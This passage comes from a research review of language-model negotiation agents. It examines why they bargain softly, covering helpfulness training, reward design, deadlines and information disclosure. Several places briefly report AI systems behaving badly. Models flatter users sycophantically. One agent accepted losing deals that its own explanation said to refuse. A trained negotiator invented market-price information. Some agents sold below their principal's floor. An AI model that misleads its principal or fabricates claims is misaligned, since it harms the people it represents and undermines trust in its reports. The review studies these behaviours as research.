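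Knowing the other side's priorities brought contracts about a third closer to the frontier with both models. As the researchers emphasise, the information did not reliably benefit the agent that held it, but the two principals together wasted less when both agents had it. Ignorance of the other side's priorities therefore explains part of the joint loss in this experiment, though most of the distance to the frontier remained even when both agents had the lists.

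The remaining loss was fairly small. If both sides gained equally by moving to the frontier, closing the distance of 0.053 would give each about 0.04 more on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scale makes losses look smaller because its zero point is the worst contract the agent could sign rather than a realistic alternative to the deal.

### Not knowing what one's own side wants

All the agents in those experiments knew exactly what their principals wanted. Real agents usually don't, which was the main problem in Project Swap, the book market run by Anthropic. To measure how much the agents had learned from their five-minute chats with employees, Anthropic had each employee rank ten books and compared the rankings with the agents'. For any two books, the agent and its principal agreed on which was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

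Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but many swaps could still be bad at that accuracy. Suppose two agents exchange books whenever each believes that its principal would prefer the other book, and each belief has an independent 61% chance of being right. Both people then gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and one loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. When both lose, it is because the agents were wrong about the books rather than because they bargained badly, and a tougher agent would have been just as wrong. Actual swaps were probably better, since an agent can look for books it is confident about and its principal may have expressed a strong preference.

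Anthropic's conclusion that agents traded well is compatible with the poor trades in AgenticPay and the car negotiation. A book swap has few terms to balance, so once an agent knows which books its principal would like, there is little left to negotiate. In the other experiments, the agents had precise information about their principals' preferences and still missed good combinations of terms. An agent buying a car for a real person could misjudge how much the person cares about the warranty and then trade it away for too little.

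### Would longer talks help?

Extra rounds help most when the agents know little and use the rounds to learn. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with a simpler trade, in which two agents held different amounts of two resources and each placed more value on the resource the other had plenty of. They tested ten models, pairing each with itself, and varied how much each agent knew about the other's values. In each negotiation, they scored the final deal and the best offer either agent made. A low score for the best offer means the agents never found a good trade, while a gap between the two scores means they found one but didn't complete it.

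In one example with Claude Sonnet 5, ignorance and early closing together left half of the possible gain unclaimed. Neither agent knew anything about the other's values, and they stopped after exchanging one unit of each resource, though they could have made the same trade again. When each agent knew which resource the other preferred, they exchanged two units of each and captured the whole gain.

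In six of these markets, the researchers also varied conversation length from two messages to twelve. Longer conversations raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents knew only their own values, but by only 2.8 points when they knew both sides' values exactly. Eight of the ten models benefited more from longer conversations when they had less information. Conversation can therefore make up for some missing information, although six markets are too few to estimate how much.

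In that experiment, the shortest limit allowed only one offer and a reply, so the agents had no chance to explore. AgenticPay's agents had 20 rounds and stopped after three to seven, so raising the limit would probably change nothing. The benchmark rewards quick agreement by taking off 1% for each round, but that is too little to justify such short talks. An even split of 60% of the surplus in round 5 scores 47 out of 100, while an even split of 80% in round 10 scores 65.

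The agents also needed to learn which terms mattered most to the other side, because creating value depends on that information. Before each message, AgenticPay's prompt required an estimate of the other side's price limit, a guess at its tactics and a plan, but it didn't specifically require agents to identify those priorities. Without these three steps, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 24.5 to 20.3 on a subset of 32 tasks. A more elaborate method that simulated the opponent raised it to 25.9, but the gain was smaller than the benchmark's normal variation between runs.

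Poor calculation is a less likely explanation, at least for simple trades. Erdogan and colleagues gave a third copy of the model both sides' exact values and asked it to propose the trade with the largest total gain, which the two agents could accept or refuse. All four models they tested this way came close to the maximum. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, where the only terms were quantity and payment, the flagship models captured almost all of the surplus before discounting. With more terms, there are more combinations to search. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of resources to ten, GPT-5.1 captured 63.8% of the possible gains if it knew how the other side ranked the resources, and 80.4% if it knew the other side's exact values.

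The laptop's buyer and seller would need only one question: "Which matters more to you, the delivery date or the payment date?" An honest answer could raise each side's gain from $50 to $80. Even if the extra round cut all gains by a third, each side would still gain about $53, which is more than they would get without asking.

The buyer also takes a risk by answering. A seller that knows how much the buyer wants early delivery could insist on immediate payment and still offer delivery in five days, which would leave the buyer with $40 and the seller with $90. If the alternative is the even split, the buyer gains on average from answering honestly as long as the chance of the seller doing this is below 75%.

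The sellers in the car negotiation mostly used such information to accommodate the buyer, but some newer models use it to increase their own gain. In the resource trades, GPT-6 Sol captured 97.7% of the possible gains when each agent knew only how the other ranked the resources, but 90.8% when each knew the other's exact values. Agents with exact values made more counteroffers that increased their own gain and reduced the total. In the markets where the second mover had the better opportunity to make such counteroffers, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and the first mover's fell by 22.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also achieved larger total gains with rankings than with exact values. With only two issues to trade, an agent may therefore do best to reveal which one matters more to its principal but not how much more.

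## Does training for helpfulness make agents soft?

A common explanation for soft bargaining is that training a language model to be a pleasant assistant also makes it a poor negotiator. Hua and colleagues argue that developers train assistants for cooperative conversations, where openness and readiness to agree are useful, and that these habits hurt a principal whose interests conflict with the other side's. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest the same explanation for early concessions but don't test it. The idea is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it directly on haggling, and the closest experiment found roughly the opposite of what a simple version would predict.

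### From pleasing users to conceding

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents instead of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

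Preference training can cause soft bargaining only if it makes models more inclined to agree with people. That inclination must also extend from the user to others in the conversation, and it must lead to worse terms, not just friendlier messages.

There is good evidence that training for helpfulness makes models more agreeable toward users. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it sides with a user's opinion against the facts or its own judgement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data. Human judges tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

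In theory, preference training doesn't create agreement from nothing. It makes some of the base model's existing answers more likely and others less likely. In the standard formula, the trained model gives an answer *x* with probability

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀ is the base model's probability, *r* is the reward, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model. Suppose a base model concedes in 30% of cases and refuses in 70%, β is 0.25, and conceding earns 0.5 more reward than refusing. The odds of conceding are then about 7.4 times higher after training, which raises the probability from 30% to 76%. If refusing earned 0.5 more instead, the probability would fall to about 5%.

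How training for helpfulness affects bargaining depends on what the judges reward. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. That condition may well hold in conversations about politics or someone's poetry, but less obviously in haggling, because a person judging a buyer's agent from the buyer's point of view would presumably prefer a refusal that saved money.

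### Whom does the agent try to please?

A negotiating agent could try to please its principal or its counterpart. Pleasing the principal would call for hard bargaining, so training for helpfulness can explain soft bargaining only if it leads the agent to please the counterpart instead.

One reason this might happen is the format of the conversation. Chat models receive general instructions in a system prompt and the user's messages in user turns. Albayaydh and Zhao's published sample code puts the principal's interests in the system prompt and the counterpart's messages in the user turns. A seller asking for more money therefore appears in the role of the person the model learned to help. One could test this explanation by delivering the seller's messages in another form, such as tool output, and checking whether the buyer's agent concedes less.

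Existing tests of sycophancy could also help answer this question. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) lists several, including SYCON Bench, which measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure. This resembles a concession curve, but tracks opinions instead of prices. If the same tendency causes sycophancy and soft bargaining, models that abandon their opinions sooner should also concede sooner when they haggle.

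An agent that seems to want approval may instead be avoiding conflict. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared patterns of activity inside a model for different kinds of sycophancy, and by default the instruction-tuned model looked more like it was avoiding conflict than seeking approval. In a negotiation, an agent that seeks approval would probably concede more to a counterpart who sounds disappointed, while one that avoids conflict would probably try to end the argument, either by accepting or by walking away.

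### Agents with agreeable personalities

The most direct experiments on agreeableness give agents a personality in the prompt. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents negotiating a refund gradually gave up more than 40% of what they had first asked for, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared language models with people in disputes between buyers and sellers. More agreeable agents scored lower, but people's scores were not significantly associated with any personality trait, so the models may be exaggerating what an agreeable person would do.

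An agent's personality can affect whether it accepts a deal more than whether it moves from its opening offer. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), a disagreeable GPT-4o moved from its opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% normally, but accepted a deal in only 1%. With the same personality, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-3 moved in 47% and 56% of runs, down from 88% and 94%.

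Being disagreeable can therefore lower a negotiator's score. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), simulated job candidates negotiated with an AI hiring manager over a fixed number of points. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time and averaged about 5,230 points. Disagreeable candidates never reached a deal and averaged 4,180, which is evidently the score for ending without one.

These experiments show that a model will concede when asked to play an agreeable character, and that the character can be overdone in either direction. Whether an ordinary assistant is soft for the same reason, and whether post-training made it so, remain open questions that require comparing models before and after post-training.

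### Better at predicting people

In the largest such comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open-weight models on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The people had divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or played one of two simple games repeatedly with the same opponent.

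The researchers gave each model the rules and the conversation up to the moment of a decision. They recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject", and correlated these probabilities with what people did. They left out comparisons where a model gave too little probability to valid answers or where both models predicted poorly. The base model won 213 of the remaining comparisons and the post-trained model won 22. In the haggling game, the base model won 25 and the post-trained model won 1.

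The experiment tested how well models predict people, and none of the models made or accepted an offer. Its results don't show that post-training makes models too nice to understand real negotiators. A perfectly rational negotiator could also be bad at predicting people, because people often don't behave rationally.

The correlation doesn't even show whether the post-trained models expected too much agreement. Suppose people would accept three offers 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Predictions of 50%, 70% and 90% would correlate perfectly with these rates despite being 20 percentage points too high, and so would predictions of 10%, 30% and 50%, which are 20 points too low. To test for softness, one would have to compare the average predicted acceptance rate with the actual one.

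The post-trained models predicted people's first-round decisions better, by 39 to 33 in the haggling game, but did worse, by 56 to 1, from the second round on. They also predicted better when people played a game only once (57 to 14) or chose between lotteries (62 to 28). Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models predict that people will behave as they ideally should, which works until people begin to bluff, retaliate or return favours. A negotiating agent that predicts this way could misjudge its counterpart in either direction.

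### The same games before and after post-training

No published experiment appears to have compared how the base, imitation-trained and preference-trained versions of one model bargain in the same price negotiation. One obstacle is that base models are hard to use as agents. In the prediction study, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid answers when the prompt ended in a half-finished data field, but less than 10% when it ended in less structured text.

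The closest substitute is a study of cooperation games, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). It compares three versions of models from seven families: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version with further training. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 earlier rounds. In the donation game, for example, each of three players decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that the other two gain a larger amount in total. The table shows how often the models cooperated, averaged over four payoff settings.

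| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared fund | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Limit use of a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donate to the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer to pay for a shared benefit | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In these games, models cooperated less after post-training, the opposite of what we would expect if it made them generally eager to please. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

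The difference grew as the models gained more experience of the other players. When Liu and colleagues increased the visible history from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the models that had supervised fine-tuning, and 11 points in those that had further training.

But this is only limited evidence against the helpfulness hypothesis. The base models donated about 54% of the time regardless of how much good a donation did, as they would if they barely understood the game and chose almost at random. Some of the drop may have occurred because the trained versions understood that keeping the money paid more. Each version also played only against copies of itself, so a small drop in generosity could have grown over many rounds as players reacted to one another. The further training was not always meant to make models pleasant, since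 one of the seven families is built for mathematics. In a sixth game, two players do best if both claim a large amount, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. The trained versions claimed more than the base models in this game, which is the more cooperative choice.

Refusing to donate is also different from refusing a price. A player that refuses to donate keeps its money, while a buyer that refuses every price gets no laptop. An agent could be selfish in the donation game and still accept poor terms when buying a laptop.

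### Tough bargainers among post-trained models

All five models in the contest run by Bergemann and colleagues had gone through post-training, yet they bargained very differently. The top model was OpenAI's o3, and the accommodating buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are their average shares of the surplus in completed deals:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
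| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Post-training doesn't prevent a model from bargaining hard, at least when the prompt recommends it, as this one did.

The helpfulness hypothesis doesn't easily explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. As a buyer, the model gave up 67% of the remaining distance to its ceiling in each round, compared with 47% for o3. It also had the shortest negotiations and closed only 86.4% of the possible deals. As a seller, it did about as well as GPT-4.1 and closed 94.9%. A general tendency to please the other side should have hurt it in both roles. Conflict avoidance fits the buyer's results better, since it could explain both the quick concessions and the failed deals, but it doesn't explain why the seller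 did well.

Another result fits the hypothesis better. In negotiations where no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its floor in 11.5% of its games against o3, an unusually tough buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages over all five opponents were 2.3% and 1.9%, so neither sold below its floor to any other buyer. When o3 sold to itself, it never went below its floor.

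### Teaching a small model to hold out

Further training can make a soft agent much firmer. Hua and colleagues' method, SocialRL, starts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that they call the base model even though it has already had ordinary post-training. The model practises six tasks: two kinds of price negotiation, two ways of dividing goods, a job offer and scheduling. It gets a reward only at the end, based on how good the outcome is for its own side. With a separate version trained for each task, the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as GPT-4.1's 0.625.

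Before this training, explicit rejections made up between 0% and 3% of the model's actions in the four tasks where the researchers counted them. After training, they rose to about 14% when the model divided a set of items and 20% when it negotiated a job offer, and they usually came with a counteroffer or an explanation.

In Microsoft's marketplace task, where the untrained buyer had opened close to its ceiling, the trained one opened at 36.1% of it on average, or $217 for the laptop. Training raised the buyer's score from 0.174 to 0.838. In the calendar task, training made the agent schedule fewer meetings, 74% instead of 92%, but the share of tasks in which it got its user's favourite available slot rose from 16% to 38%. (The "before" figures here come from a version already trained on the marketplace task.)

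The trained agents also stayed polite:

| Task | Polite messages, before and after | Firm messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing camping supplies | 16% → 59% | 1% → 11% |
| Dividing items | 8% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| Buying from a classified ad | 53% → 51% | 3% → 23% |
| Job offer | 35% → 40% | 2% → 43% |

A message counts as firm if it contains a phrase such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable". Hua and colleagues describe the new style as polite commitment. The percentages don't show how often a single message was both polite and firm, but an agent evidently doesn't have to become rude to stop giving money away, so a friendly tone is poor evidence that an agent is soft.

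Some of the untrained model's apparent softness may have been honesty, because training on better outcomes also led the model to make up information. The untrained buyer revealed its private target price in 52.7% of its messages about classified ads. After the model had imitated example negotiations, this fell to 1.0%, but 29.6% of its messages now mentioned market prices or similar items. The task provided no such information, so the model had invented some of it.

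### A disposition or a missing skill?

If the training had removed a general tendency to please, a model trained on one task should have become firmer in the others. That happened with the two price negotiations. Training on classified ads raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the marketplace raised the classified-ad score from 0.318 to 0.502. But the buyer trained on the marketplace got slightly worse at scheduling, and its score for job offers fell from 0.479 to 0.371. Training on scheduling cut the classified-ad score almost in half, to 0.167.

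This looks more like learning to haggle over prices than losing a tendency to please. The evidence isn't conclusive, because intensive training on one task can make a small model worse at others.

The untrained model may never have learned some of the necessary moves. Only 3% of its opening offers for classified ads were below its own target price. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the model on this task, apparently because the model so rarely opened low that there was little to reward, so Hua and colleagues first had to show it examples. Post-training might have suppressed low openings, or the model might never have used them much. Testing the original base model could show which.

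Poor foresight is another possible cause. In a separate experiment, the untrained model identified the other side's preferences 62% of the time but predicted its next action only about 54% of the time. Hua and colleagues then trained the model on examples from GPT-5.2 that included predictions of the other side's reaction. This improved the model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and raised its average score in four tasks from 0.454 to 0.546. Training on examples that contained only the actions raised the score to 0.500. Across the trained versions, better predictions of the next action correlated with better results, but better knowledge of the other side's preferences did not.

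A buying agent that can't tell the seller is about to lower the price has a good reason to accept the current one. It would look too eager to agree even if it had no tendency to please anyone.

### When the reward favours any deal

Training can also produce soft agents by rewarding them for closing deals. Suppose the laptop's seller asks $520. The buyer's agent can accept, which secures 0.4 of the surplus, or insist on $480, which would secure 0.6. If it insists, the seller either agrees, with probability *q*, or leaves. Insisting is better for the principal if 0.6*q* is more than 0.4, which means *q* must be above about 67%.

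Now suppose that during training the agent also earns a bonus *b* for any deal. It then earns more by insisting only if

*q* > (0.4 + *b*)/(0.6 + *b*).

With a bonus of 0.3 for reaching a deal, the agent should hold out for a better price only if the seller's chance of agreeing is above 78%. With a bonus of 1, the threshold rises to 88%. If the reward depends only on whether there is a deal, the agent should accept immediately. A penalty for failing to reach a deal has the same effect as a bonus of the same size. The agent learns to accept a worse price when its principal would have risked the deal for a better one, although nobody rewarded it for being nice to the seller.

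Ordinary agent training could easily include such a bonus because, as Hua and colleagues point out, tests of agents generally measure whether the agent completed its task.

Bergemann and colleagues found that training could make agents either softer or more selective. They first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. This made most of the agents more selective. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. It got better terms when it did sell, but not enough to make up for the lost sales. Its average share of the surplus in completed sales was at most 68% in any price range. Counting failed sales as zero, its share was no more than 34%, compared with 38% before the training.

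The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The larger seller's deal rate rose to 99.0%, and its share per deal went back to about 40%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that was zero for walking away and potentially positive for closing. This part of the reward was also zero for accepting a loss, which may be why the smaller model again sold below its floor in 4% of the negotiations where no good deal existed, up from 0.5% after imitation.

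For the larger seller, the return to closing deals was an improvement, because it raised the average gain over all negotiations. The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain:

| Training stage | Share of surplus per deal | Deal rate | Average over all possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.4% | 53.5% | 12% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 69.8% | 28% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | – | at most 20% |

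Reinforcement learning lowered this buyer's surplus, even though surplus was part of the reward. A preference for closing deals can't fully explain this, because closing every deal at 20.4% would still earn less than the buyer earned before training.

The rest of the reward may have contributed. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from correctly formatted messages, commands that ran properly and consistent offers. An agent that immediately accepts a deal worth 0.2 of the surplus could collect all 1.5 points and score 1.7. An agent that negotiates 0.5 of the surplus, but formats a tenth of its messages badly and fails one of the two consistency checks, also scores 1.7. Long negotiations offer more opportunities for mistakes, so this reward could have favoured short ones.

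Giving an agent no reward for walking away doesn't always make it soft. SocialRL also gave no reward for a failed negotiation in its marketplace task, and its buyer became much firmer. The reward depended only on the outcome, and every marketplace scenario had a bargaining zone.

### Small sellers that got tougher anyway

An explicit penalty for failing to agree doesn't always make agents soft either. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. A seller earned between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and lost 0.3 if there was no deal. Even the worst possible contract was therefore better for the seller than walking away. The seller also received a small penalty if the negotiation lasted more than nine of the twelve permitted rounds.

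The trained sellers generally got better terms, even though this reward seems designed to make them give in easily. The table shows how much their scores rose in negotiations with two frontier models they had not encountered in training. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the model.

| Size of seller | Gain at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
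|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The bonus formula suggests why. A penalty for failure makes an agent concede only if holding out might lose the deal, and these buyers nearly always agreed to something. In each comparison, the seller closed a deal both before and after training in at least 84% of the scenarios. A seller at little risk of failure can ask for more even if the penalty is large.

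At the higher learning rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in 76.6% of negotiations, up from 2.4%. Those terms would have been worth an average of 0.741 to the seller, about 0.13 more than the final deals. High opening demands may explain part of the gain, but the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most and opened with terms only 20.7% of the time. The prompt also instructed sellers to begin conversationally, which partly explains the untrained sellers' vague openings.

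When the larger sellers trained at the standard rate, most of their gains came at the buyer's expense. The buyer lost 88% as much as the 12-billion seller gained and 93% as much as the 31-billion seller gained. At the higher rate, the figures were 55% and 48%, so roughly half of the gain came from better contracts. Each seller trained only once at each rate, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

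### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

SocialRL's success is compatible with every explanation considered here. A reward for good terms should help an agent that tries to please its counterpart, but it should also help one that values closing too highly, doesn't know how to make a low opening offer, can't predict what the seller will do next, or merely mirrors a friendly counterpart. In each case, the agent earns more when it learns to hold out.

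Failed training is just as hard to interpret. The smallest Gemma seller learned almost nothing at the standard learning rate, but tripling the rate produced a gain. The initial failure therefore did not mean that the model's softness was too deeply ingrained or that the model was too small to negotiate.

Whether training makes an agent softer depends on which examples the model copies and which outcomes earn a reward, rather than on the type of training. Imitation made most of Bergemann and colleagues' agents more selective, but it made SocialRL's agent softer in a game about dividing camping supplies. The share of games in which that agent conceded too much rose from 17.3% to 29.4% after imitation, then fell to 13.6% after reinforcement learning. An assistant could have learned soft bargaining from polite examples in supervised fine-tuning, before any training on which answers people preferred.

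A better test would show the same conversation, in which a seller asks $520, to versions of one model from different stages of training. Each version would choose from a fixed list of replies: accept, refuse or name a lower price. If preference training causes the problem, the acceptance rate should jump after that stage. It should also be lower when the same offer comes from an automated price list, because there is nobody to please. An agent that has merely learned to close deals would accept equally often from the seller and the price list.

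## Does the negotiation setup make agents soft?

Some experiments would make almost any negotiator look soft. Suppose the laptop's seller asks $595, the rules allow no counteroffer, and nobody else is selling a laptop. A buyer who would pay up to $600 gains $5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so even a selfish, perfectly rational buyer accepts.

Six features of an experiment can push an agent toward an early or poor deal: instructions that treat a deal as success, no penalty for a poor price, a limit on rounds, a counterpart who always makes the first offer, no alternative to making a deal, and reservation prices that the other side can see. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers have to change it and keep the model the same. They have done this for some of the six, and the effect wasn't always as expected.

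### Instructions that treat a deal as success

An instruction to reach an agreement can have the same effect as a training bonus for closing deals. A buyer agent that counts the deal itself as an achievement may agree to pay $520 for the laptop when its principal would gain more, on average, from insisting on $480.

Nobody appears to have compared agents with and without such an instruction while keeping everything else the same. The closest test is Microsoft's purchase task, where adding a defensive prompt raised scores by at most 0.12.

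Agents can accept bad offers even when the prompt says they will get no extra reward for agreement, equality or fairness. Erdogan and colleagues gave their haggling agents this instruction. In 180 negotiations where the agents didn't know each other's exact limits, Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept a losing deal 13 times, and the software blocked the deals. One buyer that valued an item at $41.40 accepted a price of $55. In its written explanation, the buyer then calculated that it would lose $13.60 and recommended refusing. The explanation contradicted the decision in 11 of the 13 cases.

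The reply format may have contributed, because the agent had to give its decision before its explanation. It may have identified the loss only after committing to a decision. If so, putting the explanation first would help more than telling the agent to be tougher.

### A poor price that costs the agent nothing

An agent doesn't pay for the laptop, so it has a reason to want a lower price only if its instructions give it one. An agent told "You can spend up to $600" has no reason to prefer $450 to $590, but it would have one if it were told "your client keeps every dollar below $600."

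Researchers can pay human players according to their results, but a language model only gets a description of its payoff. In *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project from the group that compared base and post-trained models, 3,405 people played economic games against a language model. They earned a base rate of $6 an hour plus a bonus that averaged another $6 an hour and depended partly on how well they did.

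No one seems to have tested how much that description matters when the model stays the same. A clear goal may not be enough to prevent soft bargaining. The buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but when their budget was generous, they still tended to accept the first price within it.

### Deadlines and the last offer

A limit on rounds gives bargaining power to whoever can make the last offer. In Erdogan and colleagues' haggling game, a buyer and a seller exchange two, four or six messages about one item, and the final message can only accept or reject. Because the number of messages is always even, the side that opens also gets the last chance to name a price. Delay also doesn't reduce the surplus, so if both sides know each other's price limits, a rational opener can hold out for almost all of it, however many messages the rules allow.

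The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals when both sides knew both limits.

| Model on both sides | Messages allowed | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 98.7% | 17.4% |

When a negotiation is limited to two messages, a GPT-5.1 seller looks very tough if it opens and very soft if it replies. Both results are close to what theory predicts, so neither is much evidence about the model's character. The six-message results are more informative. GPT-5.1's openers could have held out for nearly all of the surplus but gave up a quarter to a third of it, so they were soft by this standard even though they got the larger share.

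People also do worse in the replying role. In one of GLEE's games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. People earned 6.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash when they made the first proposal and 17.1 points less when they replied.

The deadline can even reverse a judgment about whether an agent bargained softly. In a sample game from GLEE, Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Each round of waiting costs Bob 10% of the money's value and costs Alice nothing. Alice asks for $900, Bob refuses and proposes an even split, and Alice accepts immediately.

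Accepting $500 in the second round is a good decision for Alice because the game has a deadline. Bob makes the tenth and last offer, and could demand everything then. To avoid that, Alice would have to leave him 90% in round nine, which leaves her $100. Working back in the same way to the second round, she can expect only about $344. Without a deadline, accepting $500 would be very soft, because Rubinstein's formula gives the whole sum to a player who loses nothing by waiting if the other player does lose by waiting.

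Deadlines don't always produce quick deals. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiating a hiring contract with a limit of four, five or six minutes. The agents reached a deal in only 12 of 300 negotiations, compared with 97 of 300 when each turn showed them how much time was left. They wrote about the same number of words in both conditions. An agent that isn't told how much time is left may not make concessions it would have been willing to make.

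In GLEE's price negotiations, allowing ten rounds instead of one also raised the share of correct outcomes by 9 to 11 percentage points. An outcome was correct if a sale happened when both sides could gain, or no sale happened when they couldn't. A short limit can therefore give the responding side worse terms without making deals more common.

### No alternative to dealing

In GLEE's game of dividing a sum, a player who dislikes an offer can't leave. Refusing only passes the turn to the other player, and the money loses value each round for any player whose payoff is discounted over time. If the rounds run out, both get nothing. Under these rules, a poor offer is worth accepting whenever continuing is likely to bring a worse result.

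In GLEE's price negotiation, the seller can stop talking to the buyer, Bob, at any point and sell the product to another buyer, John. Negotiation researchers call the best option outside the talks a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* treats the BATNA's value as the walk-away payoff, below which a rational negotiator should not accept a deal.

However, John pays only what the product is already worth to the seller. If the seller's floor for the laptop is $400, John offers $400, and the seller gains nothing by selling to him. The seller can use his offer to leave a bad negotiation with Bob, but not to demand a better price. If John offered $470, the seller would have good reason to refuse anything less from Bob.

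An alternative is most useful when the other side can make a final offer. Suppose the laptop's buyer could get an identical one from a shop for $540, a gain of $60. If the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the shop lowers the most the seller can charge from just under $600 to just under $540. With unlimited rounds and a discount factor of 0.9 on both sides, the shop makes no difference, because the buyer can already expect to gain about $95 from haggling and wouldn't leave for $60. An experiment with few rounds and no alternative therefore puts the side that replies at an especially large disadvantage.

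GLEE doesn't measure how much having John as an alternative changes the result, because its two games also differ in whether delay reduces the agents' payoffs. An alternative gives an agent a reason to hold out, but the agent may not act on it. GLEE's 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date, but its account of what refusing an offer achieves applies to any model.

### When both sides know both limits

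When negotiators know each other's reservation prices, they know whether a deal is possible, but also how far they can push each other. In GLEE's price negotiations, the first effect was stronger. Telling each player what the product was worth to the other raised the share of correct outcomes by 7 to 13 percentage points.

Erdogan and colleagues studied disclosure with ten newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They used three games: the trade in resources, the haggling game and the auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each model played the same markets at three levels of disclosure. Agents knew only their own values at the lowest level and everyone's exact values at the highest. At the middle level, the haggling agents learned only that a profitable price existed, and the auction agents learned how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked.

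For haggling, the researchers scored how evenly a deal at price *p* divided the surplus between a seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v*:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

An even split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. For the laptop, $500 scores 1, $580 scores 0.36 and $591 scores 0.17.

Some models reached more deals when they knew the exact values, but the deals were less even. With four messages allowed, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 28 of 30 negotiations when it knew the exact values, up from 21 when it knew only that a deal was possible. The average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7 went from 24 deals to 30, and its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

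In the auctions, exact values mostly had the opposite effect on trade. The table shows the share of the possible gains that the six agents achieved together.

| Model in all six roles | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The share fell for every one of the ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also fell by between 4.9 and 14.6 points in all six mixed pairings tested, so the drop isn't limited to copies of one model trading with each other.

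Grok 4.7 therefore looks more accommodating in one game and more stubborn in the other after receiving the same kind of information. The rules may explain this. In the haggling game, an agent sees a demanding offer before it answers, and it gets nothing if it refuses the last one. In the auction, everyone names a price at the same time and nobody can revise it. A buyer who bids $440 for the laptop and a seller who asks $560 fail to trade, even though both would have accepted $500.

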